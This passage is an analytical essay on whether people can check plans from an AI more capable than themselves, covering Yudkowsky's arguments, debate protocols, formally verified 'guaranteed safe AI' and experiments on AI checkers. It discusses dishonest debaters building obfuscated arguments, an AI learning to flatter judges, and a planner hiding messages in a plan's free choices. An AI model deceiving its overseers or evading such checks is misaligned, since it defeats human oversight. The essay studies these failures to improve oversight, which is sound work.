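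In point 28, Yudkowsky argues that an AI smarter than people in some domain considers options that they don't, so they can't foresee everything it might do or work out all the consequences of its outputs. He adds in point 29 that those outputs act on the real world, a huge domain that people only partly understand, so people can't tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good. In point 30, he applies this to pivotal acts. If people can't carry out the act today, the AI's plan must rely on something about the world that it knows and they don't, at the least that this particular sequence of actions leads to the desired result. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and that people could use safely, but only after checking it.

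In a 2021 discussion, he had given the example of an AI that designs microscopic machines and supplies megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms. No human could work out what all those instructions would do, much as a person in the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner without understanding why the air comes out cold.

The doubtful step in point 30 is from "people didn't know this" to "people can't check it". The van's dispatcher also didn't know the planner's 187-kilometre order of stops, but can confirm its length with a calculator. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs the AI to be unable to pass on the missing knowledge in a form people can test. That seems plausible for the atom-by-atom instructions. It seems much less plausible for, say, a new argument that persuades governments to sign a treaty, though people might struggle to tell whether the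 argument was honest.

Yudkowsky also sets a high standard when he asks people to work out all the results of a plan. Nobody knows all the effects of a new bridge, but engineers approve bridges because they can rule out the failures that would kill people. A checker needs to rule out unacceptable harm, and it can sometimes do so without predicting everything else. But engineers have learned from many bridge collapses, and Yudkowsky's central worry is that people won't get to learn from a first failure with AI.

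The sand-pile reply has a drawback. People who reject every plan they can't follow are safer, but they may be left with plans they could have made themselves. Yudkowsky made this point about AI that only proposes plans and leaves people to carry them out. If the plans are strong enough to save the world, he thinks that having people carry them out doesn't make them much safer, and if they are too weak to do damage, the AI might as well be a rock. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the arrangement would help somewhat, because a plan that people carry out can kill everyone only if it is too complicated for them to see where it leads. He thought there was a reasonable chance that plans could do enough good before they became that complicated. They disagree about whether any plans lie between the two extremes, and neither offered an example that would settle it.

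MIRI has kept to this position. *The Problem* (2025), its introduction to AI as an extinction threat, refers readers to Yudkowsky's list for most of the case that alignment is hard. It also predicts that weak AIs will have an odd mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills, while strong ones will fall well outside the human range. If so, a checker who can follow the early plans will soon be unable to follow later ones. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the wider argument for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

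One reply to the book is that people never need to judge a superintelligence's plans. They would only have to align a first AI slightly more capable than themselves, whose work would go little beyond what they could evaluate. That AI would then align a slightly more capable successor, and so on. This makes the human check much easier, but the outcome would depend on that check and on every later handover. If each of 50 handovers had a 99% chance of preserving the AI's good intentions, the chance of preserving them through the whole chain would be about 60%. The odds would be better if early AIs got better at alignment as fast as the task got harder, as supporters of the idea expect.

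Yudkowsky challenges the first step of such schemes. Suppose a grant-maker runs an essay contest on what it is getting wrong about AI risk, and its judges keep giving the prize to whoever says the risk is even smaller than they thought. An AI trained on those verdicts would learn to reassure the judges. A defender of delegation replied that developers could train the AI to imitate how careful people improve their views over time, then let it think for much longer than people could. The judges would still have to recognise careful thinking, but that might be easier than recognising the right answer.

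### One vital property

In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says that people can't safely leave it to another AI to align a system if surviving that system depends on even one property they can't reliably check. His candidates for such a property are whether the system is strategically deceiving people, whether it builds another AI, and whether it extends concepts such as "human" and "dead" to new situations as people would. He doesn't claim that most important properties are hard to check.

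The same logic applies to plans, because a safe plan has to meet every vital condition. Suppose there are 20 conditions, and the checker can test 19 of them perfectly but can't test the last. If one plan in ten fails the last condition, and these failures are unrelated to whether a plan meets the other 19, one in ten of the approved plans will be harmful.

One commenter objected that a property such as deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can detect. If a training method keeps producing AIs that deceive in detectable ways, developers can stop using it or study the simple cases to understand the subtler ones. This seems a sound way to learn that a method is bad, but a riskier way to conclude that one is good. The same commenter thought that anyone already committed to building a powerful AI had a fairly low chance of success.

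Developers could also try to make the hard property easier to check. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is most optimistic about AI doing alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods. Developers could then use a great deal of that research to help safely automate the rest, including the conceptual work that is harder to judge.

Wentworth is nearly certain that Christiano is wrong about checking, yet he thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully outsource most alignment work to AI. His argument about one vital property is valid, but a checker doesn't always have to test that property directly. It can require another feature that is easy to see and guarantees the property, just as a limit on every loop guarantees that a program halts. Nobody has yet found such a feature for strategic deception.

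## The view that AI systems can argue a plan's merits before a weaker judge

Wentworth's buyer chooses refrigerators badly partly because nobody in the shop gains anything by telling him what to look for. Some researchers think developers could give the checker of an AI's plan more help by training a second AI system, as capable as the planner, to find fault with the planner's proposals. The checker would then only have to judge between the two systems. On this view, a well-designed procedure can widen the checking advantage.

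### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems see a question and each commit to an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. One side's win is the other's loss. Developers would train both systems by having them play many such games, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." *AI safety via debate* treats whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question.

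"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of planning a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can easily rule on it once the debaters raise it. They don't discuss the beaches or Alaska's summers, because each side picks the argument that serves it best. The exchange is therefore evidence about the arguments they left out, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better. If the plan were the delivery van's route, Bob might say that the bridge after the seventh stop is too low, and the judge would look up its height.

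### From NP to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory. It assumes that the judge can do only quick, polynomial-time checks, while the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. A judge who sees one answer with its certificate can settle problems in NP. With an opponent, the judge can also settle claims such as that the van's 187-kilometre route is the shortest. Alice states the route, Bob tries to produce a shorter one, and the judge only has to add up two lists of distances. If Bob finds a shorter route whenever one exists, his failure to find one shows that Alice is right. The claim that a plan is safe has the same form, so Bob could search for a realistic circumstance in which the plan does unacceptable harm.

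More rounds of reply and counter-reply let the judge settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and coNP, along with perfect play in games such as Go when the number of turns is limited. Most theorists think PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

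For example, suppose a program runs for 2^20 (1,048,576) steps and the judge can check one step per second. Checking every step would take about twelve days. Instead, Alice states the result and the program's state at the midpoint, after 524,288 steps. If her result is wrong, then either the program doesn't reach her midpoint from the start, or it doesn't reach her result from her midpoint. Bob, who has run the program himself, points to a half that contains an error. Alice then states the program's state at the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after 20 rounds only one step is left. The judge runs that step and sees whether Alice was right about it.

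If Alice is honest, every stretch Bob could pick is correct, so she wins. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round. The judge never learns what most of the program did, and relies entirely on Bob's ability to spot a mistake.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much a judge needs to read. In their version of debate, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob names one that he disputes. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed output and its two inputs, which total log₂ m + 3 bits for a computation of m operations, or 23 bits for 2^20 operations. They also prove that for any problem a polynomial-length debate can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. They estimate this at around 20 bits for an input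 of length one million, whatever the problem's complexity. That is somewhat optimistic, because their bound also depends on the size of the judge's program. If the program's size is the square of the input's length, the bound is about 43 bits, which is still very small.

A judge may read the few bits that decide a debate without understanding them. The 2018 proposal gives the example of a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to whether one short inference about "left adjoints" and "forgetful functors" is valid. A judge who has never heard of either term could still rule on the logic, because the inference has the form of a simple syllogism. The proposal says readers will probably feel uneasy about this, and that only experiments can show whether people are good enough at judging this way.

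### Flaws that neither side can find

All these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which matters because Bob has to find the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics questions before human judges. They found ways to block several dishonest tactics. For example, when debaters exploited ambiguous wording, the remedy was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved when the statement was made, which wouldn't know how the argument had developed since. But they had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments with a flaw that neither side can locate.

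To build an obfuscated argument for a doubtful answer, a debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, then argues that this claim supports the answer. The debater defends that claim in the same way, and keeps going with each new claim. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything, without knowing which of them are false.

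A cleaner example uses a number that is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the range in which the smaller factor could lie into 1,000 intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these 1,000 statements is false, but he can only guess which, with a one in 1,000 chance of being right. If Alice divides the interval he chooses in the same way, his chance falls to one in a million.

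Bob can protest that the argument must have a flaw somewhere. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge would see almost the same thing in both cases: a long argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, another who says it probably has a flaw, and a series of inspected steps that all turn out to be correct. A judge could learn to distrust arguments about factors, but in the physics debates Barnes and Christiano saw no way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

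They concluded that people can trust a debated argument only if it is short enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many flaws. They thought many important decisions lack such an argument. An expert may have good grounds for being 90% sure of something but be unable to write out, in a reasonable time, reasons that a layperson could check step by step. A planner that has learned from long experience which plans work would be in the same position.

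### Two repairs and what they assume

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one AI, Alice, writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. A second AI, Bob, reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge rules on that step alone. The honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The paper gives the example of an AI that proposes a plan and argues at length that carrying it out will have the desired outcome.

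The price is that the full argument has to exist and that Alice has to write it down. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI's own reasoning can be quite short while the version that people could judge is too long to produce. There is also a catch in the claim that the number of human judgements is constant. To allow for people who answer inconsistently, the 2023 protocol assumes that small changes in how people would answer each question alter the conclusion by at most K times as much. The number of judgements then grows with K², and even for K = 1 the published procedure calls for some 20 million samples of the one disputed judgement. (A version that the team formalised in Lean uses different constants.)

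*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that nobody writes out in full, but changes who has to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob only has to give a probability for each. Alice then has to pick a sub-claim where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen sub-claim, and a human judges the last one. In the prime factors example, Bob would give each interval a 0.1% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know which interval contains one either, so she has no good way to dispute his estimates and gains almost nothing from her hidden flaw.

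This protocol requires Alice's honest arguments to be stable, meaning that if each sub-claim had at most a probability ε of turning out the other way, the conclusion would change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small. Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim she relies on. If she has no stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects it, so instability reduces the protocol's usefulness, not its safety. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's workload includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each stage, and this factor exceeds a billion when q is ten. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem that came from a faulty definition of stability.

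*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for each individual question. Bob looks at the structure of Alice's argument. If a small error could overturn it, he says so and she loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, without needing to know which one is false, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. The probability of picking each sub-claim depends on how much the conclusion rests on it.

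Suppose Alice says a claim is true because most of the 99 papers on it are sound and support it. If she says 66 of them do and the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says only 50 do, she may have misdescribed just one, and Bob's chance may be as low as one in 50. The same arithmetic applies to safety arguments with 200 conditions.

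| What the conclusion rests on | Chance that one debate lands on a false statement | Debates needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 papers, with 66 said to agree | about 1 in 4 | 11 |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 50 said to agree | 1 in 50 | 149 |
| A plan that is safe only if all 200 conditions hold | 1 in 200 | 598 |
| A plan that does serious harm only if at least 20 of 200 conditions fail | 1 in 10 | 29 |

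These figures are for arguments with one layer and for the hardest case, in which Bob has no idea where the error is. With several layers the chances multiply, so three layers, each with 200 conditions that must all hold, would give Bob one chance in eight million. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if people's judgement is a black box, meaning that the debaters and the judge can ask for verdicts but can't inspect how people reach them.

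They consider the restriction natural, because people should distrust any argument that combines many fuzzy judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. Arguments for a plan's safety are often of this kind, as Wentworth's point about one vital property implies. Debate would therefore work much better on plans that can tolerate many failures. But someone would still have to show that the plan can survive 19 failures, and that these failures would not all share a cause.

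### Experiments with human and AI judges

The 2018 proposal included a small experiment without human participants. The judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two other programs, which could see the whole image, then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. This raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the program arguing for a wrong digit didn't have to commit to one in advance, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. Neither program could show a false pixel, so the experiment tested how well an opponent can counter misleading selections of true evidence.

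Studies in 2023 and 2024 moved to questions in ordinary language. In a typical design, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, which stood in for the AI's greater knowledge. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI or person argues to the judge for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in these studies were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate, and that many of their errors with human consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), one of the studies found that stronger AI consultants got judges to agree with them more often and made the judges less accurate. A planner that argues for its own plan before a lone checker is in effect a consultant, so these results are evidence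 against simply asking a capable AI to explain its plan.

The gains from debate were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the whole problem and lacked only the ability to solve it. This is closer to the position of someone checking a plan. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate in such verifiable fields, comparing it with consultancy and with showing the judge only the answer. Its title indicates that debate helped. Showing only the answer is the more demanding comparison, because a consultant who is wrong half the time may leave the judge worse off than no help at all.

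*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on disputed factual claims. Every type of judge did better with debate than with consultancy. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did about as well, at 69.8%. AI judges given human-like personas reached 78.5% when the debaters knew the personas.

In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported less encouraging results. It describes five experiments with 507 people in all, and more than 40 experiments with AI judges, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and those who had been less confident gained more. The paper also says that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for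 that increase is 1.0, so the data don't support the claim. The weaker AI judges did not improve. This matters because Irving and colleagues expected to save human time by training AI models to predict the judge's verdicts.

Debate seems to help people judge, but even with its help they were wrong about three times in ten in the 2025 study and more than four times in ten in the 2026 one. These rates combine all kinds of errors. Someone approving plans would mainly want the rate of false approval, meaning how often judges accept an argument that something harmful is safe.

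### When the disputed step is a forecast

A judge can settle a dispute about a plan correctly if the final claim is something the judge can look up, such as the height of a bridge or the waiting time for a passport. But the final claim is often a prediction. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The consequences of a plan are similarly hidden until someone carries it out.

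Chance events also defeat the halving method. Suppose Alice claims the van can finish its round on one charge, and supports this with a simulated trip. Each of the 21 legs has a one-in-five chance of light traffic, and in her simulation the traffic is light on all of them. The chance of this is about two in 10^15, but whichever leg Bob challenges, the judge will find nothing odd about it, since light traffic on a single leg is quite common.

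The 2018 proposal left this problem open, and the 2023 protocol solves part of it. Alice has to state a probability for each chance event, and she and Bob then generate a random number together, so neither can control the outcome. Bob can dispute the probability, and the judge settles the dispute by sampling. The 2023 paper's example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. If Alice says that three in four people would find a particular study flawed and Bob disagrees, a group of raters gives its opinion of that study.

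To check a traffic forecast, the judge could sample past journeys. But for how a rival government will respond to a new policy, or what an untested drug will do to people after ten years, there may be nothing to sample except opinions. A debate could then establish at most that people would approve the plan after long and careful thought, and the 2023 paper does not settle what happens when human judgement is wrong on some questions. Such forecasts also tend to combine many weak pieces of evidence. Alice can give an overall estimate and let Bob attack any part of it, but Irving and colleagues were confident in this method only when the parts combine in a way as simple as addition.

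Developers could still use debate to train planners, since training can tolerate some wrong verdicts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how a developer might argue that a system trained this way is safe. The argument assumes that the stakes are low, meaning that no single mistake does great damage, and that no obfuscated arguments succeed. Someone deciding whether to approve an irreversible plan can't assume that the stakes are low.

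Debate can also deal with forecasts that nobody can check. Irving and colleagues would tell judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Bob could then win by showing that a plan's safety depends on something neither he nor Alice can predict, even if he can't show that the plan will end badly. The judge would then reject the plan. But Bob could make this argument against nearly any plan that affects the real world, so a judge who always accepted it would approve almost none.

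## The view that a plan should come with a formal proof of safety

A debate about a plan often ends in a forecast that the judge can't check. Some researchers would therefore require the planner to supply a formal proof that its plan is safe, and have a small, trusted program check the proof. People could then use a planner they considered dangerous, because they would carry out only plans whose proofs passed.

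*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts that a formal safety guarantee needs. A world model describes mathematically what the AI's outputs would cause, including the modellers' uncertainty. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the plan meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation stays below some limit. The AI's outputs can affect the world only after the verifier approves them.

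Verifying the proof takes little work because, as in machine-checked mathematics, a program only has to go through it once and reject any step that doesn't follow. The check is the same whether the planner found the proof by luck or by searching for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a program needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, and those lines are all that people have to read. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people therefore needn't discover the proof, understand it or check it themselves. Longer proofs take longer to check, and some true claims may have no short proof. But the planner chooses the plan, so it can look for one that it can prove safe.

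### A tank that can't overflow

Suppose an AI plans how to fill a 1,000-litre water tank that supplies a village. Its plan is to read the level once a minute, open the inlet valve for the next minute if the level is 900 litres or less, and otherwise keep it shut. The specification is that the level never exceeds 1,000 litres. According to the world model, the tank starts with 200 litres, the gauge is accurate, at most 60 litres a minute flow in while the valve is open, nothing flows in while it is shut, and the villagers only take water out.

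The planner claims that the level never exceeds 960 litres. Write L for the level at one reading and L′ for the level at the next. The proof has three lines:

- At the start, L = 200, which is below 960.
- If L ≤ 900, the valve opens, so L′ ≤ 900 + 60 = 960.
- If 900 < L ≤ 960, the valve stays shut, so L′ ≤ L ≤ 960.

The level starts below 960 litres and cannot end any minute above 960. It can't pass 960 between readings either, because the same limits apply throughout the minute, so it always stays below 1,000. Checking this takes one addition and a few comparisons. A checker who tried to simulate every possible future would never finish. Even if the villagers' demand could only be high or low in each minute, a single day would have 2^1440 possible histories, a number with 434 digits.

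A student could find this proof. For a power grid with thousands of interacting parts, finding a limit that every step preserves might be extremely hard, but confirming it could still be fairly quick. So although a claim that nothing will ever go wrong has no short certificate in general, it can have one when somebody has designed the system with the proof in mind.

The model allows for any amount of water use, including amounts no village would use, instead of predicting how much the villagers will use. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, calls this a sound overapproximation in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees may be vague, but it is correct if the temperature stays below 50, and that may be all the proof needs.

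### When the bound is wrong

Now suppose that the water company replaces the main, and 120 litres a minute flow in when the valve is open. One night the gauge reads 890 litres and nobody is using water. The valve opens, and within a minute the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, and the verifier would accept it again, but the proof establishes only that the tank can't overflow if the inflow never exceeds 60 litres a minute. Reading it more carefully would not reveal the change in the pipe.

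A more cautious bound would have helped. If at most r litres a minute can flow in, any threshold up to 1,000 − r is safe, so a bound of 120 would have lowered the threshold only from 900 to 880. But too cautious a bound can make a plan useless. A bound of 1,000 litres a minute would be true of almost any village pipe, but the plan could then open the valve only when the tank was empty.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend further protection while the plan is running. A monitor checks whether events stay within what the world model allows, and a simple backup system takes over if they don't. If the level rose from 400 to 520 litres in one minute, the monitor would detect that the bound was false and could shut a second valve. If the new main came into use while the tank stood at 890, the monitor would detect the error too late. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*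 called monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anybody who believed in the guarantee. That seems unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model's assumptions and the monitor tests them.

Errors in the model can also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one step per minute and ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year. The true probability could be much higher, since most errors in the model would not make the tank overflow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. For the tank, this would help only if somebody also inspected the pipe, because the proof would pass every time.

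### The cost of the specification

Wentworth objects that, for ordinary software, stating what he wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the program, and that he often doesn't understand what he wants well enough to state it. If the same is true of plans, a proof saves the checker little effort, because the effort saved on checking goes into writing the specification.

The tank's specification was a single inequality, which a plan can satisfy by never opening the valve, leaving the village without water. Suppose the engineers add that the level must never fall below 100 litres. No plan can guarantee this, because the model puts no limit on how much water the villagers take out. Somebody now has to estimate the village's peak demand, including the water needed to fight a large fire. The engineers may also have forgotten to require that the water stays fresh. A planner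 trained to cut pumping costs could then let the water stand for a week because that is cheapest.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. They give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Proving this would require a definition of harm and a very detailed model of what people do with advice. They also warn that a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop doing so once an AI optimises against it. The specification may therefore have to be more accurate for a strong planner than for a weak one.

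One reply is that a specification doesn't need to include everything people want. Ammann says it usually only has to define which states of the world are off-limits. The specification for a self-driving car, for example, can require the car to avoid collisions without defining what a correct image of a pedestrian looks like. Some designs require even less, only that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety. For the tank, shutting the valve is always safe, so the verifier would only need to confirm before each opening that the next minute's water will fit.

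AI can also help write specifications, for instance by searching for plans that satisfy a draft but that people would hate. It would probably find the plan that never opens the valve. A person still has to recognise such plans as failures, which is much easier when the flaw is an empty tank than when it is a subtle side effect of a new drug.

A dangerous planner could also hide information in the choices that the specification leaves open. Any whole-number threshold from 0 to 940 litres is provably safe for the tank, so the planner can choose among 941 plans, and its choice could carry almost ten bits of information. A plan with millions of free details could contain a long message or a concealed instruction. Ammann would also require a proof that the plan is the only one that meets the specification, so that the planner could only supply that plan or decline to answer. This works if the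 specification asks for the highest safe whole-number threshold, which is 940. Writing a specification that only one plan can satisfy would be far harder for most of the tasks people want from advanced AI.

### Cells, people and other things that are hard to model

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols and that the physical world is too complicated to turn into symbols accurately. He pointed out that engineers had verified software on the lander that carried NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars, but their guarantee did not cover the landing itself or even a short circuit in the computer. He also thought advocates were promising failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe answered that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't rely on a zero failure rate. This corrects Dickson's description of the proposal, but a limit on the probability of harm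 still depends on the model of the world.

The sharpest dispute is about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted machines that make DNA to come with proofs that the DNA is safe. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson thought predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a whole human body.

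Ammann replied that a checker could show that a virus can't infect people without predicting the course of an illness. It would be enough to check each protein the virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This requires a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a body. She accepts that the test is beyond current abilities and would also reject some useful gene therapies.

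Her answer shows how a cautious model can make an impossible prediction unnecessary, but it also narrows the claim. The proof could establish that a virus will not enter human cells, but a virus that destroyed the wheat harvest would also pass. Somebody would still have to list the other ways a piece of DNA could do harm.

Overapproximation seems weakest where a plan depends on how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier could require the plan to be safe under all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could model human psychology this way to prove that an AI will not exploit it. If the set includes everything a person might do after reading a message, the verifier will reject almost every message. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit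 chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally to complaints about weak models, arguing that every way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down where outsiders can challenge them. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this has only moved the problem "around a bit", and that the effort would be better spent on asking directly what could go wrong. But a plumber who can't read the proof can still dispute an explicit bound on inflow.

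### What people had built by 2026

The best demonstrations come from software. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites HACMS, a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency. It used formally verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, on real machines including a crewed helicopter, and they withstood sustained attempts to break in. The proofs took a great deal of human work, and the amount grew quickly with the size of the system. However, attackers have broken into some verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, which the proofs did not model.

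Ammann's text is the revised thesis of a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dalrymple launched the programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He and his colleagues hoped this would help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". ARIA has since changed these aims considerably.

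In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI because he expected fast-improving general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. He also expected proof checkers to be harder for an AI to game than ordinary tests, since a proof has to cover every case. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency then cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It said that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. By May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over as director, considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

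These changes don't refute the idea, and ARIA says its conviction is unchanged, but they suggest where proofs are practical. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall, a program that controls traffic between computers and operates in a largely digital environment. Ammann expects planning tools for energy and transport to follow as the methods mature. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, but HACMS remains the main evidence that proofs can withstand attack. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

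Losing the gatekeeper aim matters more for dangerous planners. A proof requirement protects people only if the planner has no other way to act, and an AI that anyone can talk to or connect to their own machines has many other ways.

### When it helps to move the difficulty

Requiring a proof moves the difficulty from the plan to the model and the specification. Ammann makes a similar point, writing that trust then rests on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must examine carefully. Whether this helps depends partly on how often people can reuse the model and specification. Suppose engineers need 200 hours to write and test them for the tank, and a person could check one filling plan by hand in an hour. The proof would waste effort for a single plan and match the time spent on hand checks at about the 200th, after which each new plan would take almost no effort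 to check. Reuse is also risky, because one false bound in a shared model will let through every plan that exploits it.

A formal proof helps most when the harm is easy to state, cautious bounds still allow useful plans, and false assumptions show up early enough for a backup to act. A proof may then be worth the effort even for a plan used only once, if the plan is too complicated to check by hand and the model is simple, as in chess, where the rules fit on a page but the reasons for a good move may not.

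Yudkowsky's microscopic machines are close to the opposite case. Before approving even one design, people would need a trustworthy model of how trillions of atoms interact with living things, and a specification of everything the machines must not do. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. They may be right, but the model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can read. If the AI wrote it out, people would have to decide whether to believe a description of the world that they could not have produced and that came from the planner they were trying to check.

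## Whether people and AI models check better than they produce

A plan can be formally proved safe only if somebody can state exactly how the world works and what counts as harm. Otherwise, a person or an AI model has to read the plan and judge it. Leike and Christiano argued, mostly from human examples, that judging is easier than producing. Researchers can now measure both abilities in the same AI model, but mostly on tasks that have known answers and where nobody is trying to fool the checker. Someone approving a real plan often would have no known answer to check it against and couldn't assume that nobody was trying to fool them.

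### Judging 1,860 steps of proof

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, for step-by-step proofs for 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar competitions. After discarding badly formed answers, they had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Expert annotators marked every step, counting it as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. They marked 1,080 steps (58%) as correct.

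Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. For every solution, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps the model had written correctly (the solve rate) with the share on which its verdict matched the experts' (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher for all three models on all but a few problems. They concluded that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it, and that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

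This comparison makes models look better at checking than they are, because the solve rate and the verification rate aren't on the same scale. Suppose a solution has ten steps and six are correct, so the solve rate is 60%. A checker that approves every step will agree with the experts on those six, for a verification rate of 60%. If only three steps are correct, the solve rate is 30%, but a checker that rejects every step has a verification rate of 70%. Random guessing would get half of these yes-or-no judgments right on average, but it would rarely produce a correct step, because there are so many possible steps to write. A model can therefore have a verification rate above its solve rate with very little ability to find mistakes.

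Counting correct and flawed work separately is more informative. The table does this for four of the 29 checkers that Pandit and colleagues tested, using counts calculated from their published percentages. Each checker judged all 200 solutions, and a solution passed only if the checker approved every step.

| Checker | Step verdicts matching the experts' | Correct solutions approved (of 42) | Flawed solutions approved (of 158) | Flawed share of approved solutions |
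|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 36 | 10 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34 | 15 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 41 | 65 | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 41 | 126 | 75% |
| Approving everything | 58% | 42 | 158 | 79% |

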